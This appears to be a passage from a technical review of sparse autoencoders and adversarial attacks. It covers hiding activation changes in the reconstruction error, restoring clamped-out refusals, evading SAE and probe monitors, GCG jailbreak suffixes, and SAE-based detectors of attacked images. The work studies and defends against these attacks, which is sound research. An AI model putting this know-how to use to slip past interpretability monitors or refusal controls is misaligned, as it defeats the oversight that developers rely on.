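The whole change goes into the error, so a monitor that also tracked the error might catch it, but the error's length is a weak signal. If the error has length 40 and the hidden change has length 7 at right angles to it, the new length is 40.6, an increase of 1.5%. An attacker could remove even this increase by pointing the change slightly against the existing error.

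Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the reconstruction error has a good deal of structure. This matters because hiding a change in the error would be pointless if it were only noise that the model ignores. They took about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitted linear regressions to predict the error from h, and tested them on held-out activations. The regressions explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length and about half of the variation in the error vector itself, with the latter ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. An SAE therefore seems to miss some parts of activation space consistently, and anyone with the SAE and ordinary text can find out which.

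Later layers use the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on reconstructions, then added back either the linearly predictable part of the error or the rest. Restoring either part improved the model's next-word predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. Wes Gurnee had reported earlier in 2024 that replacing an activation with its reconstruction did more harm than a random change of the same length. According to Engels and colleagues, follow-up work found that the extra harm disappears when the comparison is with the difference between two real activations instead of a random direction. The errors are therefore no more harmful than a real difference between inputs, but that is still enough for an attacker to exploit.

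Widening the dictionary shrinks the predictable part of an SAE's error, which probably contains features that the smaller dictionary had not learned. But in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, when the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. They also kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower search for a good sparse code. This lowered the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

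### Changing behavior while selected latents stay fixed

*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that behavior can change through the error. They began with a common use of SAEs, suppressing a behavior by clamping the latents behind it (holding them at chosen values). They then searched for a small addition to the activation that would bring the behavior back while the clamp stayed on, and steered the search away from directions that the clamped latents read. This applies the earlier condition w_j · Δh = 0 to a few selected latents.

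In one test, GPT-2 had to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Clamping latents made it choose the wrong name in 37 sentences. The search restored the right name in all 37, usually without reactivating any clamped latent. In a multiple-choice test, the search restored 90 of 91 answers with no measured change in the clamped latents.

In another test, clamping certain latents made a small Gemma model refuse harmful requests. The search removed the refusal in 23 of 24 cases where the clamp had caused one. Cui and colleagues then split each successful change into parts and applied the parts separately. The part in the reconstruction error removed the refusal in 23 of the 24 cases, the part in the unclamped latents in 2, and the part in the clamped latents in none.

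Geometry may explain why the unclamped latents played only a small role even though they were free to change. Until some latent crosses its threshold, the reconstruction ĥ can move only along the dictionary directions of the latents that are already active. With 100 active latents, it can move in at most 100 of thousands of dimensions. A small change chosen without regard to the dictionary will therefore end up mostly in the reconstruction error, even if nobody is trying to hide it there.

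The result is limited because the search added vectors inside the model instead of changing the text, and Cui and colleagues present it as a diagnostic that needs full access to the model. In the refusal test, the clamped latents also drifted from their values by about 13% of their combined length. Only 15 of the 24 outputs resembled the model's original answer, and text that doesn't open with a refusal may still be garbled. After changing the latents, the clamp adds the original reconstruction error back, which is standard practice but leaves open the route that the search used.

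Researchers have optimized directly for changed behavior with unchanged latents, at least for a selected set of latents and when the changes are made to activations. Cui and colleagues also describe 2024 work by Luke Bailey and others, in which harmful behavior persisted while the activations evaded linear probes, monitors built on SAE latents and detectors of unusual activations. Evading a monitor is easier than keeping the latents unchanged, because the latents can change as long as the monitor's score stays on the safe side of its cutoff. A stricter experiment would let the attacker change only the input, penalize changes in every latent at every position, and report how much the output can change for a given change in the latents.

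### Running the model on the reconstruction

Replacing h with ĥ at one layer, and running the later layers on ĥ, prevents changes from affecting the model through the error. A change to h that leaves the code the same then has no effect, because ĥ also stays the same. A developer who always ran the model this way would know that a change at that layer can affect behavior only by changing the code. The drawback is any loss in performance from using ĥ, which is an imperfect copy of h.

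The same replacement can also test existing attacks. If an attack still works when the later layers receive only ĥ, the latents carry enough of it to cause the wrong answer. If it stops working, the essential part may have been in the reconstruction error. But the attack may also fail because the replacement damaged the model, so the test needs a control with unattacked inputs.

Stevinson and colleagues ran this test on the image encoder of a 12-layer CLIP model, in what they call a preliminary investigation. Their SAEs expand 768-dimensional activations into 49,152 latents. They generated 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked images, using attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.02, and inserted one SAE at a time. The section on adversarial images covers how individual latents changed. The table gives the share of images the model classified correctly.

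| Pictures | No SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| With random noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Attacked | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At layers 2 to 8, the model classifies ordinary images almost perfectly from the reconstruction, but the reconstruction restores the correct classification for at most 2% of attacked images. Damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain those failures. Most of the harmful signal must pass through the latents, so the latents do change when these attacks succeed, whether or not anyone could interpret the change from the labels.

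The results at layer 11 are harder to interpret. The SAE there restored the correct label for 11% of the attacked pictures but caused the model to misclassify 14% of the originals. Random damage would almost never produce the right answer out of 1,000 classes, so the reconstruction probably did remove part of the attack. At every layer, accuracy also counts any wrong class as a failure, so if the SAE changed the model's answer on an attacked picture from one wrong class to another, the attack would appear to have survived. Comparing the wrong classes with and without the SAE would show whether this happened.

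These attacks targeted only the classifier's answer, with no attempt to keep the change from showing in the latents. The test therefore covers only ordinary adversarial pictures and does not establish a limit on what an attacker could hide on purpose.

### Language models that run on reconstructions

Language models seem at first to give the opposite result. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted SAEs into six models as a defense against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Their main attack uses GCG to find a 20-token suffix for each request. On Gemma 2 9B, such suffixes succeeded 77.3% of the time without an SAE. When the team inserted an SAE at layer 20 and reused the same suffixes, success depended on how many latents the SAE allows to be active:

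| L0 of the inserted SAE | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of reused suffixes | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

The success rate of reused suffixes also depended on the SAE's depth. It was 0.9% with the SAE at layer 5 and 51.4% with it at layer 35.

A sparser SAE discards more of everything, including what the model needs to answer any question, so these results don't establish that the harmful signal was in the reconstruction error. Saiyed and colleagues report no test of general ability and judge damage to the model only by how often it complies with harmful requests that have no suffix.

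| Success of harmful requests | No suffix, without → with SAE | Reused suffix, without → with SAE | Suffix optimized through the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8% → 8.3% | 53.2% → 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% → 1.8% | 77.3% → 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8% → 33.5% | 74.8% → 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% → 26.1% | 49.5% → 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6% → 10.1% | 43.1% → 18.1% | 5.5% |
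| Mistral 7B | 48.6% → 16.1% | 53.2% → 9.6% | 16.1% |

In Gemma 2 9B, the SAE reduced the success of plain requests by 94% and that of requests with a suffix by 88%. Plain requests contain no adversarial signal to remove, so these results are not evidence that the SAE filters attacks in particular in this model. It may have made the model more likely to refuse, or less able to write a usable answer. The evidence for filtering is stronger in Gemma 2 2B, where the SAE reduced the success of plain requests by 40% and that of requests with a suffix by 87%, and in Llama 3.1 8B, where plain requests succeeded more often with the SAE than without it.

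Even there, the reused suffixes may have failed because suffixes of this kind are tuned to one model and transfer poorly to others. When Saiyed and colleagues tried them on a different model with no SAE, the median success rate was 8.75%. Inserting an SAE also changes the model somewhat, so a suffix may stop working even if the SAE has not filtered out any particular signal. In the other direction, suffixes optimized with the SAE in place and then used on plain Gemma 2 9B succeeded 26.0% of the time at an L0 of 11 and 43.8% at 310. Success rises with L0 in both directions, as one would expect if a less sparse SAE leaves the two versions of the model more alike.

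The last column of the table gives results for an attacker who knows about the SAE and optimizes the suffix through it. Such a suffix can affect the output only through the latents, so the 38.1% for Gemma 2 9B shows that latents can carry a jailbreak. The low figures for the Llama models are much weaker evidence that their latents cannot. The optimized suffixes did worse than no suffix at all on Llama 3.1 8B (14.2% against 26.1%), and also on Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker can always leave the suffix off, so these searches failed to find the best available attack. In a test on 50 requests, increasing the search from 500 to 1,500 steps raised the success rate of suffixes optimized through Llama 3.1 8B's SAE from 24% to 64% against the plain model, so the shorter search had stopped too soon.

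The CLIP result is the more informative of the two because it has a control for damage, and the damage is small at three of the four layers. However, it is preliminary and covers only one model. For language models, measuring accuracy on ordinary questions at each L0 would help to distinguish a lost signal from a damaged model. So would testing a random 20-token suffix as a control, like the noisy pictures in the CLIP experiment. An SAE trained on normal text may reconstruct any gibberish badly, which would weaken the attack even if the harmful part of the signal were unrelated to the error.

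## Where the fragility comes from: the model, the dictionary or the encoder

When a small edit to a text switches a latent on or off, the cause may lie in the model, the dictionary or the encoder. The model may turn the edit into a large change in the activation h, in which case the new code may correctly describe a different activation. The dictionary's directions may not match the model's features, or several of them may be nearly interchangeable, so that a slight change in h makes another direction the best fit. Or h and the dictionary may both be fine, but the encoder returns a code that a slower procedure would have corrected.

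The remedy for fragility depends on its cause. If the model's own representations fail to distinguish two things, no change to the SAE will help. If the dictionary is poor, it has to be retrained. If only the encoder is at fault, one can keep the dictionary and compute the latents another way. The word-swap experiments don't identify the cause, because Li and colleagues' probes showed that a broad topic could still be read from h but not that h was unchanged.

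### Three features in a plane

Take a layer with only two dimensions and three features, whose directions have length one and lie at 0°, 60° and 120°:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, 0.87)

The overlaps v₁ · v₂ and v₂ · v₃ are both 0.5, and v₁ · v₃ is −0.5. Suppose an SAE has learned these three directions perfectly, its encoder scores each latent by projecting h onto the latent's direction, and a latent switches on when its score exceeds 0.6.

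If feature 1 is present alone at strength 1.1, the three scores are 1.1, 0.55 and −0.55, and only latent 1 is on, which is correct. If feature 1 rises to 1.3, the scores become 1.3, 0.65 and −0.65, and latent 2 also turns on, although feature 2 is still absent.

Sparse coding does not make this mistake. It doesn't score each latent separately but looks for a sparse code that rebuilds the whole activation. The usual version solves a small optimization problem for every activation:

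minimize ½‖h − W_dec z‖² + λ Σ_j z_j over z, with every z_j ≥ 0

Here h is (1.3, 0). Any positive amount of feature 2 or feature 3 would raise the second coordinate above zero, and nothing in the dictionary could bring it back down. So feature 1 alone is the only exact answer, though the penalty λ makes its strength come out slightly below 1.3. An iterative solver finds this answer by checking its reconstruction against h. The encoder's code rebuilds 1.3v₁ + 0.65v₂, which overshoots h by 0.65v₂, so the solver would lower latent 2. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*: when two directions overlap, activating one latent should reduce the evidence for the other, and an encoder that sets all its latents at once cannot do this.

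Better encoder weights would only postpone the error. Let w be any row that the encoder might use for latent 2. Since v₂ = v₁ + v₃, it follows that

w · v₂ = w · v₁ + w · v₃

and at least one of the two terms on the right is at least half of the left-hand side. An encoder with a fixed threshold that detects feature 2 at strength a will therefore also fire falsely on feature 1 or feature 3 at strength 2a, whatever its weights are.

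The same identity causes a different error when features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1. Then h = v₁ + v₃ = v₂, which is the activation feature 2 would produce alone. The scores are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the encoder activates only latent 2. Sparse coding gives the same result because it can reconstruct h with one latent instead of two. Both misidentify the features in the input, but nothing that uses only h could distinguish the two cases, including the model's own later layers. If an attacker raises features 1 and 3 together, the error is therefore in the model's own representation, and latent 2 accurately describes the activation its later layers receive.

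Two different codes with at most k active latents each differ in at most 2k places. They can produce the same activation only if some set of 2k or fewer dictionary directions is linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them equals zero with at least one nonzero weight. Such collisions are therefore impossible if every set of that size is linearly independent. In a plane any three directions are dependent, so this condition guarantees unambiguous codes only when one feature is present at a time. Theorists usually require a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, under which the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every code with at most 2k active latents.

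Fragility can also come from the dictionary. Suppose that the model has a feature at 5°, that the SAE has learned two directions at 0° and 10° instead, and that only one latent may be active. The best latent for an activation at 4.9° is the one at 0°, but at 5.1° it is the one at 10°. If the activation has length 1, moving it by 0.0035 is enough to switch the active latent. Replacing the encoder would not prevent this, because the best possible sparse code makes the same switch.

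Something like this seems to happen in vision models. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, report that SAEs often split one visual concept across several directions. Neighboring patches of the same region then get different latents, and the map of where a latent is active has holes inside the object it should cover. They attribute this to two properties of SAE training. First, when the number of active latents is fixed, the dictionary that reconstructs best may have directions that each mix several concepts. Second, the training loss treats every patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches and their codes in the same way would not change the loss, so nothing in training favors a latent that covers a whole region over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

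### Interference inside the model

An exact coincidence like v₁ + v₃ = v₂ is unlikely in a real layer, but an attacker can approximate one by combining many small overlaps. Suppose that 1,000 features each overlap with feature j by 0.03 and that an input raises each of them by 0.02. Each adds 0.0006 to the score of latent j, for a total of 0.6, which would take the latent from zero to the threshold in the planar example.

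Sparse coding probably wouldn't recognize this as a false signal. If the 1,000 directions are perpendicular to each other, the activation moves by 0.02 × √1000, or about 0.63. Since 0.6 of this lies along v_j, the movement points nearly in the direction of feature j, with a remainder of length 0.2. "Feature j at strength 0.6" is a much shorter description of the movement than a thousand tiny increases, so a procedure that favors sparse codes will choose it. The activation has also actually moved, so later layers receive the same misleading signal. Gorton and Lewis add that the damage can compound from layer to layer, because the false features at one layer are inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit interference again.

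In small artificial networks, where researchers can vary superposition, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis extended this with a network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability, apart from a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. They also tested the reverse direction by training networks on attacked inputs as well as clean ones (adversarial training), which reduced the number of features per dimension. The ordinary networks they examined had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust ones.

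Stevinson and colleagues present evidence that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability. In their synthetic classifier, the most effective perturbation changes each input in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes' directions, which points straight across the boundary between them. Attacks transferred between models 5% of the time when the models arranged their features differently and 98% of the time when the arrangements matched. The features in these experiments are class directions, not SAE latents.

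The evidence from realistic networks is weaker because nobody can set their superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis could only compare image classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. At the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers better, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found a small difference in the same direction, with 2.65% less reconstruction error for the robust model.

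It is less clear whether robustness generally reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) repeated the result in small networks and found that adversarially trained networks drop more features, so they are more robust partly because they represent less. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated the number of features in networks of different sizes and found that adversarial training did not always reduce it. As capacity grew, the effect shifted from removing features toward adding them. In a ResNet-18, the architecture that Gorton and Lewis used, the early layers lost features while the deeper layers gained many. Better SAE reconstruction may therefore have a cause other than fewer features.

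Superposition also explains why encoders make mistakes of their own. When directions overlap, an encoder can fail to identify the features in an activation even when the activation contains enough information to do so.

### A limit on one-pass encoders

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE whose encoder is one linear map followed by a ReLU cannot recover all the features that compressed sensing can recover, up to their signs, from the same activation. The theorem assumes N features, of which at most K are present at once, with K at least 2. A layer mixes them linearly into M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but at least K log(N/K), and the mixing has the restricted isometry property.

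The proof assumes that such an encoder exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Let feature i be present alone at strength s. A correct code requires a score of exactly s for latent i and a score of zero or less for every other latent.
2. Because K is at least 2, features i and j may also be present together. Latent i must still score exactly s.
3. Before the ReLU, scores are linear, so latent i's score for the pair is the sum of its scores for the two features alone. Feature j must therefore contribute exactly zero to latent i.
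4. The same holds for every pair. A table with one row per feature and one column per latent then has the strengths on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and a table like that has rank N.
5. The encoder computes all these scores from only M numbers, so the rank is at most M, which is less than N. This is the contradiction.

The third step matters most. A ReLU removes the effect of negative interference when a feature is absent, but not when the feature is present and the interference lowers a score that should be positive.

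The theorem requires exact strengths for every permitted code, which is more than most SAE users need. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier work proves one-pass encoders can succeed with high probability when the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the right dictionary. An encoder can also get every strength slightly wrong and still activate the right latents. For example, suppose overlaps never exceed 0.05, at most three features are present, and their strengths lie between 1 and 2. An absent feature then scores at most 3 × 2 × 0.05, or 0.3, and a present one scores at least 1 − 2 × 2 × 0.05, or 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 always separates them.

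That margin disappears when more features are present. With 64 features and the same overlaps and strengths, interference could reach 6.4 in the worst case. An attacker looks for bad cases, so a worst-case theorem suits the problem better than one about random codes. Still, an attacker who can change only the text can't produce every possible code, and we can't tell from the proof how often real prompts produce the codes that cause errors.

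Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate roughly how much a better procedure could gain. By their formulas, recovering concepts from a pool of a million, with 100 present at once, takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear procedure such as sparse coding and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions. An SAE encoder is a linear readout with a cutoff added, so it may well miss features that the activation contains. However, the formulas leave out constant factors, and nobody knows how many concepts a real layer represents.

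O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by pairing every true feature with a latent and averaging the correlations, so 1 means perfect recovery. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. The difference was slightly bigger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary and trained only the encoder, the version with a hidden layer again did better, by nearly 10%, and optimizing the code separately for each activation did best.

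In a real model, nobody can supply the true dictionary. When the methods had to learn one, sparse coding still beat the SAE by more than 10%. But optimizing the codes with the SAE's learned dictionary scored about the same as using the SAE's own encoder. Better inference no longer helped, which suggests that the learned dictionary was now limiting the score.

O'Neill and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 is harder to draw conclusions from. They compared 500 latents from each method by how well GPT-4o's descriptions predicted when the latents fire, which measures the quality of the descriptions and not whether the codes are correct. The encoder with a hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for the SAE. Sparse coding, which addresses the optimization problem most directly, did no better than the SAE, although they say their implementation was not well tuned for this scale.

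### Whether better inference rescues a learned dictionary

Two papers from 2026 examine where the fragility comes from and seem at first to disagree. Both use artificial activations, so the right answer is known. Both also freeze a trained SAE's dictionary and replace its encoder with FISTA, a standard iterative solver for the sparse coding problem. In each round, FISTA takes a step that reduces the reconstruction error, then shrinks every latent toward zero. A latent that switched on by mistake in an early round can switch off later.

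Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. They trained SAEs on 5,000 examples in which one feature never occurred together with half of the others, then tested recovery on data that included the missing combinations. Recovery was between about 0.15 and 0.4 with the SAE's encoder, and about the same when FISTA replaced the encoder but used the SAE's dictionary. A method that learned its own dictionary by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates reached 0.75 to 0.95, though it too deteriorated with thousands of features. Recovery was nearly perfect when FISTA used the true dictionary.

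The poor results come from the SAE's learned directions, whose average cosine similarity to the true ones was only about 0.2 to 0.35 in problems with 5,000 features. The encoders also activated mostly wrong latents. With ten features present, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, and fewer than 1% of them were right. A TopK SAE activated the correct number, but only 3% of them were right.

The paper's appendix gives a more mixed picture than its conclusion. The main comparison used a single value of the sparsity penalty λ. With other values, recoding raised recovery from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs with 5,000 features, which still left most of the gap to the true dictionary. The TopK SAE was also an exception when there were only 100 features. Its directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and sparse inference with that dictionary apparently reached about 0.87. In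 another experiment with 100 features, the TopK encoder scored only 0.35 to 0.45. Recoding therefore seems to have helped considerably in the one case where the dictionary was good.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found the same dependence across a wider range. They generated a million activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features each, and varied the total number of features. These are the results when every feature was equally common:

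| SAE and number of features | Similarity of dictionary to the truth | Recovery with the encoder | Recovery after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, about 3,000 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU, about 6,000 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU, about 9,000 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU, about 12,000 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK, about 3,000 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK, about 6,000 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
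| TopK, about 9,000 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| TopK, about 12,000 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Recoding removed about 85% of the shortfall from perfect recovery with the best ReLU dictionary, but about 1% with the worst. The comparison is imperfect because recoding the ReLU SAE with about 9,000 features also raised the average number of active latents from 62.5 to 92.8. Still, the pattern is clear enough, and it fits both papers. Correcting the encoder's errors achieves little until the dictionary is nearly right.

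Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to which situation one is in. For the TopK SAE with about 9,000 features, recoding raised the share of variance explained from 0.403 to 0.427, while recovery of the true features stayed at 0.048. The solver improved the reconstruction using the wrong features. This also limits what we can infer from Engels and colleagues' finding that replacing the encoder with a slower search lowered the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%. The encoder's reconstruction was close to the best available on ordinary text, but two codes with similar errors may have quite different latents.

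It is uncertain where real dictionaries fall in that table. Choi and colleagues found that, on artificial data, dictionaries close to the ground truth also tend to agree with each other when retrained from different random seeds. On four small vision and language models, the average similarity between seeds for six existing SAE designs works out to about 0.71. If the relation carries over to real activations, ordinary dictionaries lie somewhere in the middle of the table, where recoding corrects some errors but leaves many. It may well not carry over, because two training runs can also agree on the same wrong directions.

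*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested an SAE whose encoder had an extra layer of 256 units, using three features in two dimensions. The SAE recovered combinations of features that had occurred in training almost perfectly. When two features appeared together for the first time, it assigned the activation to a combination it had been trained on, and the answer was completely wrong. Sparse coding got the new combination right because it uses only the activation and the dictionary, and doesn't depend on which combinations occurred in training. Adversarial inputs are likely to produce unusual combinations, so a larger learned encoder, which did well in O'Neill and colleagues' tests, could do well on ordinary text and still fail against an attacker.

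None of these experiments included an adversarial attack. On real models, Engels and colleagues varied the inference method while holding the dictionary fixed, but they measured reconstruction, not whether the latents were right. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested their method on Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers trained on its codes averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE's codes and 95.6% for the raw activations. But the method changed both the dictionary and the inference, so the gain could come from either.

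### Recoding attacked activations

A fairly simple experiment would separate the three causes. Researchers would run the token search of Li and colleagues against an SAE's encoder, as before, and save the activation h before and after each successful attack. They would then recode both activations by sparse inference with the same dictionary and measure how far h moved. Doing the same for synonym swaps and random tokens would show how much h and the recoded latents change without an attack. The most likely explanation would depend on the combination of results.

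| Movement of h | Recoded latents | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than after a synonym swap | Stay the same | The encoder misread an activation that had hardly changed |
| No larger than after a synonym swap | Change, but rebuild nearly the same activation | The dictionary has nearly interchangeable directions |
| Much larger | Change | The model's activation really changed, through interference or because the new word matters |
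| Much larger | Stay the same | The encoder reacted to a movement that the dictionary has no direction for |

Even a short Δh can switch a latent if it lies along the latent's encoder row, so one should report not only the length of Δh but also how much of it lies along that row and how much along the latent's dictionary direction. If an attack moves h mainly along the encoder row and hardly at all along the dictionary direction, the fragility probably comes from the encoder.

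Recoding should activate the same number of latents on average as the encoder does, or a difference in stability might only reflect a difference in sparsity. λ could be chosen on unattacked text to match these averages. It would also be worth repeating the test over a range of λ, since the gain from recoding varied with λ in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments.

A steady result after recoding would identify the encoder as the source of the error, but it wouldn't show that sparse inference is secure, because the search's tokens would have been chosen to exploit the encoder and another search might succeed against the solver. Testing the solver as a defense would require running the attack through it, which is possible because each FISTA step is a simple calculation with a usable gradient. Recoded latents could also be steady but wrong if the dictionary's directions are wrong, and only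 tests on artificial activations with known features would reveal that.

Recoding attacked activations with FISTA would take fairly little compute. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran 200 FISTA steps per activation on a 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, one of the models Li and colleagues attacked, and the attacks produce only a few hundred activations per dataset. A short search of preprints up to October 2026 found none that had tried this.

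## Adversarial images seen through sparse dictionaries

An attacker who can submit images has finer control than one who can only swap words. Image attacks also disturb latents, sometimes consistently enough for a detector to identify attacked images from their latents.

### What the SAE reads

A vision transformer processes an image much as a language model processes text. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes how CLIP's image encoder splits an image into square patches and turns each into a token. The encoder adds one learned token, the class token, which gathers information from the patches at each layer and serves as the output.

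An SAE can take as input the class token, each image patch separately, or the average of all the patches. Latents computed for separate patches show where in the image a feature appears, but averaging loses the location and dilutes local changes. If the patches are 32 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 image has 49 of them, so a change in one patch's activation moves the average by only 1/49 as much. That may be too little to turn a latent on or off, even if the same change would do so in an SAE applied to that patch alone.

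The CLIP attacks by Stevinson and colleagues change each pixel by at most 0.02. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Such small changes can add up to a large effect on a latent's score. To a first approximation, the score moves by the sum, over all pixel values, of each value's change times its gradient. Suppose all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 color image have gradients of the same size g. An attacker who chooses the sign of every change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.02 × g, or about 3,011g. With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.02 × g, or about 7.8g. The attacker therefore moves the score nearly 400 times as far as random noise of the same size typically does.

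Unlike an attacker who swaps text tokens, one who perturbs an image can also take many steps small enough that the gradient approximates their effect fairly well, and can undo part of a change that went too far.

### How the latents change

With their 10,000 pairs of original and attacked images, Stevinson and colleagues also compared the latents directly, using noisy images as a control. Some of their SAEs read the class token and others read the average of the patches. The team counted a latent as active above 0.1, to capture the strongest ones, and then repeated the count with a cutoff of 0.001. They plotted five quantities by layer:

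- the number of active latents per image
- the number of latents that an original image shares with its attacked or noisy copy
- the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared latents divided by the number active on at least one of the two images
- the mean strength of the active latents
- the number of different latents that activate anywhere in a set of images.

The measures complement each other. Suppose an original image has 100 active latents. If an attack turns off 40 and adds none, the original and attacked images share 60 latents, and the Jaccard similarity is 0.60. If an attack keeps all 100 and adds 60, the similarity is 100/160, or about 0.63. The similarity is almost the same, although the first attack removed information and the second added false signals. The last measure helps show whether attacks activate the same few latents on many images or different ones each time,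 which matters for detection.

The team presents these comparisons as plots, without summary figures, and offers them as directions for future research, not as established results.

The choice of token also affects how to interpret the team's reconstruction test, in which the model still misclassified nearly every attacked image. If the SAE replaced only the class token at layer 2, the attack could still have reached the output through the patches, which affect the class token at later layers. The test would be weak evidence that the latents carried the attack. The SAE made the most difference to both original and attacked images at layer 11, which is at or near the end of the model, so the patches have little or no further chance to affect the class token. The earlier conclusion about layers 2 to 8 is justified only if the SAE replaced every token.

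In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied which latents adversarial images change. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the language-model layers of LLaVA-Next, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and writes text). They then altered images until the model's answer to one prompt changed from the original class to another. This usually changed hundreds of latents. Those that changed most appeared random, with no direct connection to the change the attack was meant to cause.

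The same team also changed the model's descriptions by adding a steering vector, the difference between the average activations for two classes. About 20 dictionary directions reproduced most of that effect. The dictionary can therefore express a change from one class to another with few directions, but it did not do so for the attacks. Interference would produce this pattern, since it adds up many small contributions from unrelated features.

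However, Rajaram and colleagues also found that attacks that worked on one prompt often failed on others. An attack may have changed the answer to one question without making the model represent the new object. In that case, the latents for the new object correctly stayed off. They describe these attacks only briefly and report no noise control, so it's also unclear how many latents would change under harmless noise of the same size.

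### A detector built on latents

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for attacked images. SAEgis uses TopK SAEs trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, with the ordinary reconstruction objective and no attacked images. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, with 64 active per token.

Attacked images come in only when the developers choose which latents to watch. For each latent and image, they compute

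score = (highest activation on any image token) × log(1 + number of image tokens where the latent is active)

They average this score separately over attacked and clean images, subtract the clean average from the attacked average, and keep the 256 latents with the largest difference. The logarithm keeps latents that are active on many tokens from dominating. A latent that peaks at 2 and is active on 100 tokens scores 9.2, and one that peaks at 4 on only 5 tokens scores 7.2. Without the logarithm, the scores would be 200 and 20.

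To test a new image, SAEgis counts how many of the 256 latents are active on each image token and averages the counts. It flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold that 98% of clean development images stay below. Setting this threshold requires no attacked images, which is useful because a defender rarely knows what attacks to expect.

The tests used two collections of natural images and one of medical images, with 100 clean and 100 attacked test images from each. The attacks were SSA-CWA and two newer, stronger methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. Each table cell gives the percentage of attacked images the detector caught, then the percentage of its alarms that were correct. The last column averages the six tests in which the developers chose latents using SSA-CWA and then tested on one of the newer attacks.

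| Detector | Same kind of image, same attack | Different kind of image | Different attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three layers | 97 / 98 | 96 / 93 | 96 / 99 |
| SAEgis, one layer | 90 / 98 | 85 / 93 | 41 / 95 |
| Raw activations, three layers | 99 / 98 | 100 / 71 | 97 / 99 |
| Raw activations, one layer | 88 / 98 | 93 / 68 | 43 / 96 |
| PIP | 92 / 98 | 70 / 97 | 83 / 98 |

The raw-activation detector checks whether an image's activations are more like the average activations of clean images or those of attacked ones. PIP, an older method, classifies the model's attention patterns when it is given an irrelevant question about the image.

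The latents have a clear advantage over raw activations only when the kind of image changes. When the single-layer raw-activation detector moved from medical to natural images, it sometimes flagged every clean image. This may be largely a threshold problem, since natural images differ from medical ones even without an attack. Comparing the detectors by AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, would show whether the latents better separate attacked images from clean ones.

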